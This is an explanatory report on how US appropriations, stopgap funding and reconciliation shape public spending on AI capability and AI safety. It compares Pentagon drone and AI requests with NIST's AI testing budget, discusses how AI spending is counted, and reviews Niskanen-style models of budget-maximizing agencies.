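# How government agency budgets shape public spending on AI capability and AI safety

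## How an agency gets its money

Government agencies get their money mainly from a legislature, usually one year at a time. Some now spend part of it on building and buying AI systems, and a few spend part of it on finding out whether such systems are dangerous. In the United States, the sums for these two purposes differ greatly. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which handles drones and autonomous weapons (*Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The government's center for testing AI models, CAISSI (the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026), received about $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to a House letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

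The ratio of the two figures means little, because the first is a request and the second an enacted sum, and weapons cost more than tests anyway. Asking who chose each figure is more useful. The two sums pass through different departments, subcommittees and bills, and at most of those stages nobody looks at both.

### Before Congress sees the figure

One example is the "Artificial Intelligence" line in the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department that houses CAISSI. The line was $56 million in fiscal 2026, and the president requested $73 million for fiscal 2027.

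Work on a federal budget begins about 18 months before the year it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), so planning for fiscal 2027 began in the spring of 2025. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually starts the process by sending agencies written guidance. NIST then drafts a request, which must go through the Commerce Department before it reaches the White House. The department fits the request to its own priorities and the administration's, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. It then sends the result to OMB, typically in September, 13 months before the fiscal year. OMB's examiners review the request, their superiors review the examiners' work, and the OMB director and the president decide the amount. OMB then sends its decision back to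 the agency, a step called passback.

NIST's leadership, the department, and OMB can therefore each change the line before any legislator sees it. The National Science Foundation's guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process* identifies OMB as the final decision-maker on agency proposals. The published request is the president's figure. The agency's original request usually stays inside the executive branch, which makes it harder to test theories about what agencies want.

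The president's budget is due by law on the first Monday in February, but the fiscal 2027 budget came in April 2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows how the AI line got from $56 million to $73 million. The table starts with last year's enacted sum and adds $0.947 million for rising costs such as staff health insurance, which gives a "2027 base" of $56.947 million. It then adds a "program change" of $16.053 million, all of it for the testing center. NIST had to defend the program change at length, down to the job titles of the 34 people it wanted to hire, but spent only a few paragraphs on the base, which is more than three times as large.

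### What Congress can change

Congress may ignore the president's request, and sometimes it nearly does. For fiscal 2026, the president requested $831.9 million for NIST, and Congress enacted $1,847.1 million. That total included $663.2 million in earmarks, which is money that legislators direct to named projects or recipients. Even without earmarks, Congress gave NIST 42 percent more than the president requested.

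The House and Senate appropriations committees propose agency funding in 12 yearly bills, which their subcommittees draft. NIST is funded through the Commerce, Justice and Science bill. The administration requested $75.159 billion for that whole bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* lists $77.341 billion for the House version. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, and recommended $81.06 billion in the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

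The House committee called its total a cut of $670 million from fiscal 2026, which implies a 2026 level of about $78 billion, but the Congressional Research Service puts the same year at $82.619 billion. The two figures evidently cover different things, so the gap between the chambers' totals may be smaller or larger than it looks.

After the committees finish, the House and Senate have to agree on one text, pass it and send it to the president, who can sign or veto it. Other members of Congress can try to change an amount by lobbying the appropriators, as House members did in their letter asking for more AI money for NIST in fiscal 2027.

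All of this concerns appropriation, the law that gives an agency legal power to commit money. Authorization is a separate law, from separate committees, that permits a program and may name a sum but provides no money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the AI testing center into law, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026). Congress had already been funding the center without such a law. Passing one would not by itself add funding, but it would make the center harder for a later administration to dissolve. Defense has the same split, so its request goes before four committees, two that authorize and two that appropriate. Three of them had marked up the fiscal 2027 request by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026).

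### Instructions in the explanatory statement

The appropriations act often gives little detail. For fiscal 2026 it gave NIST's main research account a single sum, about $1.25 billion. The amounts for AI were in the explanatory statement, where the committees set out how they expect an agency to divide its money. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, the statement set a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement ("no less than" $55 million) and, within that amount, a maximum for the testing center ("up to" $10 million).

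Such statements are not ordinary statute, but Congress can give them weight. In this case, a section of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a House–Senate conference report. Agencies also have a simpler reason to comply, since the people who wrote the instructions will write next year's bill.

A dollar figure in a report can also limit what an agency does later in the year. Moving money between accounts is a transfer, which requires permission in law. Moving money between programs within one account is reprogramming, and the committees usually want notice or a say. For the fiscal 2027 bill funding health, labor and education agencies, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* defines a "program, project, and activity" as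 any item with a dollar amount in the act or its accompanying reports. Each agency must submit an operating plan within 45 days of enactment, listing its money by those items, and the committees measure later shifts against that plan. A printed number therefore gives a program's managers some protection against colleagues who want to spend the money elsewhere, but it also makes it awkward to add money when a program suddenly needs it. Reprogramming thresholds differ from bill to bill.

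### From law to contracts

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded. The act creates *budget authority*, the legal power to make commitments. Before the agency can use this authority, OMB must apportion it, releasing it by period, program or project. The agency then makes *obligations* when it hires people, signs contracts or awards grants. The Treasury's payments, called *outlays*, may follow in a later year.

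OMB can influence a program again after Congress has appropriated the money, through the timing and conditions of its release. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2024) lists the transparency of apportionment among the matters legislators may want to examine. Planning for fiscal 2026 began in the spring of 2024, and on 27 March 2026 NIST's spending plan for that year was still under review in the executive branch. The cycle had already taken about two years, and about half the fiscal year was gone.

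Appropriations and obligations can grow at very different rates, as NIST's AI budget line shows. In fiscal 2025, Congress appropriated $51 million for it and NIST obligated $38.2 million. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $56 million and NIST expected to obligate $70 million, because the account can carry unused money forward. Appropriations therefore grew by 10 percent, while obligations were expected to grow by 83 percent.

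### When the bills are late

Congress seldom finishes its spending bills on time. It has passed at least one continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Since fiscal 1998, agencies have waited an average of 118 days under these stopgaps.

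A continuing resolution usually sets a funding rate instead of listing a sum for each account. An account typically gets last year's amount multiplied by the share of the year that the resolution covers. An account that had $365 million last year would get $72 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. The resolution typically also bars agencies from using the money to start activities that had no funding the year before. Before fiscal 2018, the Defense Department identified about 75 weapons programs that this ban on "new starts" would delay.

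An established program can operate for a while under a stopgap funding law, which generally holds spending at last year's level. A program that expects to grow doesn't get the increase, and a new one gets nothing unless the agency has leftover money it may lawfully use or Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly. The longer the stopgap lasts, the more the agency's spending priorities resemble last year's.

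Fiscal 2025 is the extreme case, because Congress ran most of the government on a continuing resolution for the whole year. Such a stopgap can freeze funding for an agency's regular programs and still eliminate its earmarks, the money legislators attach to particular projects. NIST's laboratory research received $857.2 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while the agency's earmarks fell from $303 million to zero.

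Fiscal 2027 began the same way, with a stopgap. On 1 September the House passed a continuing resolution running to 11 December, past the midterm elections (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). By the end of November Congress had not completed the yearly bills, and Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expected another continuing resolution until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House had already sent over its list of additions, including more money for defense and for the Golden Dome missile shield. On 8 December the House committee released a further stopgap that would also carry two full-year bills, one for the legislative branch and one for military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Neither full-year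 bill covered NIST, whose AI line still had no final figure some 20 months after planning began.

### Money outside the yearly bills

The funding described so far is discretionary, meaning that the appropriations committees decide it each year. The Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request for fiscal 2027 placed $1.15 trillion in the ordinary budget and the other $350 billion, including most of the DAWG request, in reconciliation. Reconciliation is a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority after Congress adopts a budget resolution. The resulting law provides the money directly, as mandatory funding, outside the yearly appropriations.

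The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, defended the use of reconciliation money, which can last up to five years, while annual money usually expires in two or three. He thought reconciliation money suited one-time increases and technology that changes quickly. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, answered that such funding "bypasses the annual appropriation process" through which Congress does its oversight. He argued that if the programs were that important, they belonged in the regular budget.

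Calvert has an institutional interest, since his subcommittee's power lies in the regular budget. But the previous round of mandatory funding gives his side some evidence. Congress approved $150 billion in mandatory defense money in 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee also pointed out that continuing resolutions do not extend reconciliation money. It objected to a request for $43.4 billion in one-time funds to start multiyear munitions contracts, which it called "at best, a contradiction in terms".

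Relying on reconciliation money is a larger risk for a new office. An annual appropriation, even a small one, usually becomes the starting point for the next year's budget talks, but a reconciliation payment can be enormous and still leave no starting point. It also depends on a party-line bill passing, which was in doubt by October 2026, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

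### The British contrast

Britain settles most of this earlier and with fewer people. The Treasury negotiates with departments in a spending review, which sets ceilings for several years at once. The 2025 review fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. Parliament still votes the money every year, but only the government may propose spending, so members can reduce or reject a request but not add to it. In practice, they almost always approve it unchanged. A British agency therefore has to win its argument inside its own department and with the Treasury. It has less to gain or lose from individual legislators. A late bill is also less of a threat, because Parliament routinely votes an advance to cover the first months of the year. The ceilings bind departments more than individual programs, though, and a minister can still move money within them.

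### Three questions for the evidence

These procedures determine who may change a budget figure and when, but they don't explain why it changes. One question is whether an agency's budget grows because of its own ambition, its sponsors' enthusiasm, or events outside government. Another is what keeps the money in place once the agency has it, even when a president asks for its removal. The third is what shifts money from one purpose to another, for instance from quantum measurement to AI testing, or from buying AI systems to checking them.

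## What counts as AI spending and as safety spending

Capability spending is public money for developing, buying or running AI systems and the computers they need. Safety spending is public money for testing AI systems for dangers, researching how to make them reliable and controllable, and overseeing them. Both have to be counted to tell whether money is moving toward AI, or from capability to safety, but the US government publishes no complete total for either.

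Budgets list money by account and program, not by these definitions, and a line's name often refers to an office or a type of purchase. For fiscal 2027, the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, requested $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $29.5 billion of that under "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense), so a search of budget lines for "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

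AI is also often one part of a larger system. A single budget line can pay for a military drone's airframe, engine, sensors and radio as well as the software that steers it. Some of the work is also classified. The same request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and the public description gives little detail beyond a promise that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

Even for a small, public program, the spending figure depends on the stage at which it is measured. For NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, the appropriation was $51 million, obligations were $38.2 million, and the government's research tally lists $47.1 million. Contracts also have a maximum value, the most the government might pay if it used every option, which can be many times what it has committed.

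### Seven figures from one defense request

At least seven different numbers from the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request could be read as its spending on AI or autonomous weapons. All are requested amounts, and most of the money depends on a reconciliation bill.

| Requested, fiscal 2027 | What it covers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| $102.5 billion | The "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" section of the reconciliation request | Contains the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion |
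| More than $74 billion | Drones and counter-drone weapons across the department | Contains the $53.6 billion |
| $58.5 billion | AI and military command networks | Contains the $46 billion |
| $54.6 billion | The whole request for DAWG | The $53.6 billion plus about $1 billion |
| $53.6 billion | The Drone Dominance initiative | Inside three of the larger figures |
| $46 billion | The "sovereign AI arsenal", mainly computing infrastructure | Inside the $58.5 billion and the $102.5 billion |
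| $4.2 billion | One procurement line for that infrastructure | Inside the $46 billion |

Adding the column gives more than $390 billion, which is larger than the entire $350 billion reconciliation request.

Drone Dominance has five parts: $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software and controls that let machines operate together, and $4.3 billion for personnel and training. Only the $4.5 billion is plainly AI spending. The logistics spending includes leased sites and thousands of containers.

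All $53.6 billion goes through a single research and development line belonging to DAWG, so a count of Pentagon research spending would include the purchases. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources, defended this arrangement to reporters by saying that drone technology now changes in weeks and that the office doesn't plan to settle on one design and buy it "forever" (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026).

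The $74 billion is the sum of $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $20.6 billion for "other" autonomous and remotely operated systems in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of briefing slides. But the department's longer *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives $20.6 billion as the total for counter-drone work and includes $14.4 billion of that in Drone Dominance. If the slides use the same definitions, they count $14.4 billion twice.

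The slides probably have roughly the right total but the wrong label. The overview book also lists $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, of which $39.2 billion belongs to Drone Dominance. Adding the book's other category, $20.6 billion, gives $74.6 billion. Subtracting the full $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance leaves $21.0 billion, which matches what Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters the Pentagon wanted for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drone aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. The trade site MeriTalk reported the $53.6 billion, the $54 billion and the $20.6 billion in consecutive sentences, but adding them would give $128 billion and count Drone Dominance twice.

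The $58.5 billion covers both AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services. It includes the $46 billion for infrastructure, $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing systems and workflows, $2.3 billion for two command systems and $2.2 billion for AI research.

The $4.2 billion figure comes from reading only one budget table. Defence Blog, a military news site, treated it as the whole program because it covers the only procurement line with "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence" in its name. The other $41.8 billion consists of the "Major Equipment" line and $12.3 billion in operating funds for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks.

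The drone and AI totals come to about $133 billion if no dollar is counted twice. The sum could be $3 billion higher if the $58.5 billion excludes the classified deterrence program and a set of AI demonstration projects. It could be lower if software that steers drones appears in both totals. Much of the money would go to things few people would call AI.

Growth rates have the same problem. The Pentagon requested $16.5 billion for autonomous and counter-drone systems in fiscal 2026, so $74 billion is about four and a half times that amount. ExecutiveGov's *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* describes a tripling from fiscal 2026 spending levels, which implies a higher starting figure.

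### Counting research money and contracts

The government keeps its own tally of AI research spending. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates computing research at two dozen agencies and offices and sorts it into 12 subject areas, one of which is AI. Since the fiscal 2020 budget request, NITRD has published an AI total in two parts. "Core" AI covers projects mainly about AI, and "cross-cutting" AI covers the AI share of projects that agencies file under other subjects, such as robotics or data management.

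The two parts in NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) add up to $3.91 billion for fiscal 2024 (actual), $4.19 billion for fiscal 2025 (estimated from enacted appropriations) and $2.82 billion for fiscal 2026 (requested). The 2026 request is a third lower than the 2025 estimate, but Congress often gives research agencies more than the president requests.

The cross-cutting part is less reliable than its precise figures suggest. More than half of it comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. In each of the three years, NIH counts 40.3 percent of its large data-management budget and 24.3 percent of its computing infrastructure spending as AI. These constant shares suggest that NIH applies fixed percentages instead of counting projects. If so, an increase in its data-management budget would raise reported federal AI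 spending even if nobody started an AI project.

The totals also differ between editions. For fiscal 2024, an earlier table on NITRD's website lists $2.98 billion enacted, and the newer document lists $3.91 billion. The website's count is labeled "nondefense", while the newer document includes about $806 million from the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA. That may explain most of the gap, although the website's list of agencies includes some Pentagon offices.

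Researchers outside government estimate AI spending by adding up awards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found about $20.4 billion in federal AI awards from 2013 to 2024, including $5.9 billion in 2024. The 2024 total consisted of $5.05 billion in grants, $690 million in contracts and $120 million in "other transaction agreements", a more flexible type of deal. The report counts an award's obligations from the point when AI-related activity first appears in the award.

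This produces much larger figures than NITRD's for the same agency. The National Science Foundation made 38 percent of the 2024 grants by value, or about $1.9 billion, but NITRD credits it with $825 million in AI research for fiscal 2024. The gap is probably because Stanford counts later payments on such an award in full, while NITRD tries to count only the AI portion. The index also reports $3.7 billion in AI contracts for European countries over the same 12 years, but those figures are often contract ceilings and leave out grants, so they aren't comparable with the American ones.

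For contracts alone, Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026), in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, used a commercial database and found $675 million in obligations in 2024, close to Stanford's figure, and $7.2 billion by 2026. Over the same period, the contracts' potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, with the Defense Department holding 98.9 percent of it. The government had therefore committed about 8 cents per dollar of potential value, so reporting $91.8 billion as federal AI spending would mostly count money that agencies may never commit.

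### Relabeling

Agencies have a reason to describe existing work as AI when the government favors AI. A September 2025 memo from OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OMB and OSTP, 2025) set the government's research priorities for fiscal 2027. AI and quantum computing were at the top, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The incentive predates the memo, because three administrations in a row have made AI adoption a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

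Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year on projects it calls AI. If it reclassifies $20 million of existing image-analysis work as AI, its reported AI spending triples even though its research hasn't changed. This needn't be dishonest, since the image analysis may well use machine learning. In that case the old figure was too low, but the reported increase would still overstate the real growth.

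It is hard to establish how often this happens, because one would have to compare individual projects' labels with the work over several years, and the public tallies mostly give totals. There are some signs that the label can be used loosely. The Department of War's overview book describes the $58.5 billion as an investment in AI and command networks in its opening chapter, but as an "investment in AI" in a later one. The command networks do use AI, but the shorter label makes it easy to assume that all the money is AI spending.

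NITRD's figures are weak evidence against widespread relabeling, which should have pushed up AI's share of all the computing research in the tally. That share was 35 percent in fiscal 2024 and 36 percent in both the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request. The evidence is weak because the 2026 request came out in May 2025, four months before the priorities memo, and because NIH's apparently fixed percentages would hide some changes.

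Contractors have the same incentive as agencies, so part of the tenfold rise in contract obligations that Dawson and colleagues found may reflect new wording in contract descriptions. New wording is unlikely to explain most of an increase that large in two years.

Relabeling can also make safety spending look smaller. The government's testing center dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. NITRD's description of federal AI research refers to "AI security and resilience" and to evaluation frameworks. None of its 12 subject areas is AI safety. Someone who tracked the word "safety" could record a cut when agencies had only changed their wording.

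### Safety, counted narrowly and broadly

A narrow count of safety spending includes only work whose main purpose is to find or reduce the dangers of AI systems. For fiscal 2026, that is up to $10 million for the testing center. A slightly broader count includes all of NIST's AI research and measurement, for which Federal Budget IQ reported at least $55 million.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also belongs in the narrow count, but the NITRD tally has no separate line for it. The notes on NITRD's website place research on exploiting "flaws in an AI system's goals" in core AI, together with machine vision and specialized chips. The newer edition lists making AI "more efficient and robust" as a single aim, although efficiency is a capability and robustness is closer to safety. The totals that people use for capability spending therefore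 include some safety money, and nobody outside the agencies can separate it.

A broad count of safety spending adds security, reliability and weapons testing. In fiscal 2025, agencies classed an estimated $199.9 million of their cybersecurity and privacy research as AI-related, along with an estimated $95.9 million of their research on software quality. Much of this has little to do with dangerous AI. NIH accounts for $73.5 million of the software figure, and the category includes using AI to write software faster. The cybersecurity figure may also mix research on protecting AI systems with research on using AI to protect networks. The combined $296 million is best treated as a generous estimate of safety spending in those two fields.

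Weapons testing would add an unknown amount to safety spending. In its overview book, the Pentagon promises resources to evaluate AI tools and to "test and validate new autonomous systems to expedite delivery", but gives no sum with that promise. Although the stated purpose is speed, paying for a test that keeps an unreliable drone out of service still counts as safety spending under the definition above.

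The ratio of capability to safety spending varies widely with these choices. In the table's first two rows, safety spending is subtracted from the AI total so that no dollar is counted twice.

| Fiscal year and stage | Capability spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, estimated | Other federal AI research, $3.85 billion | NIST's AI research plus AI-related security and software quality, $343 million | 11 to 1 |
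| 2025, estimated | Other federal AI research, $4.14 billion | NIST's AI research, $47.1 million | 88 to 1 |
| 2027, requested | Pentagon AI and command networks, $58.5 billion | NIST's AI line, $73 million | 800 to 1 |
| 2027, requested | The same plus drones and counter-drones, $133 billion | NIST's AI line, $73 million | 1,800 to 1 |

The first two rows cover the same research in the same year, but their ratios differ eightfold because they use different definitions of safety. The last two rows overstate the imbalance because they include the Pentagon's purchases but none of its testing. They also compare expensive computers and weapons with the salaries of people who write and run tests. A ratio of 1,800 to 1 doesn't show that safety work is short of money by any particular amount.

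Still, even with a generous allowance for safety spending, capability spending is at least 11 times as large in every row. A single budget line with a stable definition, such as NIST's AI line, is more useful than any of these totals for tracking changes over time, provided each comparison uses figures from the same stage of the budget.

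## The theory that agencies seek the largest budget they can get

A budget line may grow because the people who run the agency push for more money. The American economist William Niskanen built a mathematical model on this idea in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He assumed that officials try to get the largest total budget they can, and worked out how much their agencies would then produce and at what cost. He expanded the paper into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), in which he argued that agencies tend to do too much at too high a cost, even when they waste nothing.

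Niskanen wrote that an official might want salary, perks, reputation, power, jobs to hand out, and an agency that is easier to manage or change. In 1968 he claimed that all of these increase with the agency's budget. His later book made an exception for ease of managing and ease of making changes, according to Cornejo Rallo (2021), *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"*, a review of the theory 50 years on. Niskanen thought that officials who only want to do good would also seek larger budgets, because they can usually do more good with more money.

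### The all-or-nothing offer

A shop's customers can stop buying when another unit isn't worth the price, but an agency exchanges a whole year's output for a whole year's budget. Niskanen argued that this lets the agency act like a monopolist who offers all of its output at a set price or none at all. He credited the insight to the economist Gordon Tullock.

The agency also has better information than its sponsor, which is usually a legislature. It has a good idea of how much the sponsor values its work, because legislators discuss that work in hearings and vote on it every year. But the sponsor doesn't know the lowest cost at which the agency could do the job.

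*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) restates the book's model in convenient notation. The sponsor values Q units of output at a total of aQ − bQ², where a is roughly the value of the first unit and b sets how quickly the value of further units falls. The minimum cost of producing Q units is cQ + dQ², where c is roughly the cost of the first unit and d sets how quickly the cost of further units rises.

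The efficient output is the quantity at which value exceeds cost by the most. At that point one more unit adds as much value (a − 2bQ) as cost (c + 2dQ), so Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d)).

A budget-maximizing agency asks for a budget equal to the sponsor's entire valuation, and the sponsor accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. (Strictly, the sponsor would be indifferent, so the agency has to ask for slightly less.) The budget must cover the agency's costs, which it does up to Q = (a − c) / (b + d), twice the efficient output. The sponsor's valuation peaks at Q = a / (2b), and producing more than that would shrink the budget. The agency therefore produces the smaller of these two quantities.

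### A costly service and a cheap one

In an example of a costly service, a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1. The efficient output is 15 units, which the sponsor values at 1,275 and which cost 825, for a net benefit of 450. The agency instead produces 30 units, which cost 2,100. The sponsor pays that full amount for output it values at 2,100, so the net benefit is zero. The loss comes from producing too many units, and an auditor would find no idle staff or inflated invoices. At 30 units, one more unit is worth about 40 and costs about 100.

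A cheap service with the same valuation might have c = 10 and d = 0.25. The efficient output is 36 units. The agency could cover its costs up to 72 units, but the sponsor's valuation peaks at 50, so the agency stops there. Its budget is 2,500 and its minimum cost is 1,125. The remaining 1,375 is *slack*, the difference between an agency's budget and the minimum cost of its output.

The agency with the costly service has more reason to cut costs, because savings raise its budget. If c falls from 40 to 30 for that service, the agency can expand to 35 units and its budget rises to 2,275. If c falls from 10 to 5 for the cheap service, the budget stays at 2,500 and slack rises to 1,625. Niskanen concluded that new agencies, and those facing rising costs, would look hard for savings, while older agencies and those with fast-growing demand "couldn't care less".

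Conybeare (1984) pointed out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that the model explains why a budget might be too high, but not why it keeps growing. In the model, a budget grows only if the sponsor comes to value the agency's output more or if costs change. Niskanen did expect agencies to try to raise the sponsor's valuation by promoting a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the government must meet regardless of cost. He thought their suppliers would help, since an agency that buys more of a specialized input tends to push up its price.

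### Slack instead of size

A flaw in the model is that the agency that provides the costly service spends its whole budget on output. This leaves nothing for spare staff or comfortable offices, although such benefits are part of why its officials wanted a large budget. David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, illustrates the problem with two imaginary officials. Most people would rather be the official with $1 million and no duties than the one with $10 million who must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms.

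*Toward a general theory of managerial discretion* (Migué and Bélanger, 1974) had presented a model based on this point, in which officials care about slack as well as output. If they care only about slack, they choose the efficient output but charge the sponsor its full valuation, so the public pays far too much for the right amount of the service. They supply 15 units of the costly service on a budget of 1,275, with 450 of slack, and 36 units of the cheap service on a budget of 2,304, with 1,620 of slack.

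Officials can't legally keep slack for themselves, so they use it inside the agency, on extra staff, travel, shorter hours or projects they like. Some slack may be useful, because staff with spare time can respond to an emergency. Slack is hard to measure, since nobody outside the agency knows the minimum cost. Busch (2002) discusses this problem in *Slack in public administration* and notes that many public management reforms aim to reduce slack, which makes it important to know whether it has changed.

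Niskanen accepted the criticism. By then he had spent two years at the White House budget office, and Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, replaced budget maximization with an official who wants income and perks. Both depend on the agency's output and its slack. If β is the weight of output in the official's rewards and γ is the weight of slack, the agency produces

Q = (β + γ) / (β + 2γ) × (a − c) / (b + d).

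This gives the efficient output when only slack matters (β = 0) and twice that when only output matters (γ = 0). With equal weights, the agency that provides the costly service produces 20 units on a budget of 1,600, of which 400 is slack. Under any weights, its budget falls between 1,275 and 2,100, while producing the efficient output would cost 825.

The restatement made the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a researcher can attribute waste to an official's preference for slack and excessive output to a preference for output. To predict which will occur, the researcher would need to know the official's rewards in advance.

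### Sponsors who bargain back

In Niskanen's original model, the legislature that funds an agency is strangely passive. As Miller and Moe put it, the legislature "simply turns its utility function over to the bureaucrat" and lets the agency choose. Niskanen explained this by arguing that legislators work through committees and seek seats on the ones that matter most to their own districts. In his account, a committee full of an agency's supporters then presents the whole legislature with a budget it can only accept or reject.

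In 1975 Niskanen added a reason for weak oversight. Finding waste takes a legislator's time, but the savings are spread across all taxpayers. An average House district pays about 1/435 of federal taxes, so a member who finds $1 million of waste saves constituents about $2,300 in total. The same hours spent on a local project would probably win more votes. Niskanen thought his simple model exaggerated the resulting losses, because party leaders can reward members for oversight.

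In Miller and Moe's model, the sponsor is a committee that represents the whole legislature and agrees to pay the agency a flat price per unit of output. If the committee reveals how much it would buy at each price, the agency can quote the price that brings in the most money. The committee can prevent this by hiding that information and making the agency first say how much it would supply at each price. Because the agency doesn't know which price it will get, its best response is to offer as much output at each price as that price would pay for, which reveals its true average cost. The committee can then choose the efficient output and pay only what it costs.

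The table applies the different assumptions to the two services.

| Assumption | Costly service: output | Budget | Slack | Cheap service: output | Budget | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency seeks budget, passive sponsor (Niskanen) | 30 | 2,100 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,375 |
| Agency seeks slack, passive sponsor (Migué and Bélanger) | 15 | 1,275 | 450 | 36 | 2,304 | 1,620 |
| Agency seeks budget, sponsor reveals its valuation (Miller and Moe) | 20 | 1,200 | 0 | 25 | 1,250 | 844 |
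| Agency seeks budget, sponsor hides its valuation (Miller and Moe) | 15 | 825 | 0 | 36 | 684 | 0 |

The budget for the cheap service ranges from 684 to 2,500, although the agency's costs and the sponsor's valuation are the same in all four rows and the agency's goal is the same in three of them. When the sponsor reveals its valuation, the agency produces 25 units of the cheap service, although 36 would be efficient. Budget-seeking officials can therefore leave a government too small. Miller and Moe's model reproduces Niskanen's results only if both the committee wants far more output than the legislature as a whole and the agency knows the most the legislature will accept. They concluded that much of the blame for excessive budgets lies with how the legislature is organized.

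Conybeare objected to their benchmark, arguing that a competitive industry would produce until average cost, rather than the cost of one more unit, equaled what buyers would pay. By that standard, 20 units of the costly service is the right amount and 15 is too few. The difference matters when costs rise because suppliers charge more, since the extra money is a transfer to the suppliers, not a loss to society.

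Real committees partly reveal what they are willing to pay. Their yearly decisions gradually make this clearer, but members and priorities change. Committees can also demand cost information in whatever form they like, down to the job titles of planned hires.

The outcome of an all-or-nothing offer also depends on what happens if the sponsor refuses. Niskanen assumed that the agency would get nothing. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal studied offers in which a refusal might leave spending at the previous year's level (Gill 1995, *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction*). Suppose the sponsor of the costly service already receives 10 units at cost, for 500, with a net benefit of 400. It will refuse any offer that leaves it with less than 400, so the agency can get at most 20 units and a budget of 1,200. If the sponsor already receives the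 efficient 15 units at cost, the agency can't expand.

In the US, stopgap funding laws keep established programs running, so their managers can't credibly threaten Congress with no services if it rejects their proposed budget. An all-or-nothing offer is more plausible for a new program, which would have no money if Congress refused.

Gill also describes a model by Jonathan Bendor, Serge Taylor and Roland Van Gaalen in which an agency can exaggerate its costs but risks punishment if the sponsor finds out. A cautious agency exaggerates less when the sponsor monitors it. The gain from exaggerating also depends on how sharply the sponsor cuts its purchases when the price rises, so agencies won't necessarily behave alike.

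### Officials who prefer interesting work

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy questioned whether officials seek the largest budget. In his bureau-shaping model, senior officials care about status and interesting work, so they would rather advise ministers in a small, expert office near the center of power than run a large organization that issues licenses or pays benefits. If a government demands cuts, they may protect the advisory work and hand the routine operations to another body, even though this makes their own agency smaller.

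Dunleavy also pointed out that "the budget" can mean several things. An agency's core budget pays for its own staff and running costs. Its bureau budget adds money it pays to private firms and individuals, and its program budget adds money it passes on to other public bodies. A larger core budget may create senior posts, but officials gain much less from money that only passes through their agency. A research agency that forwards most of its money to universities could therefore double its program budget with little benefit to its managers.

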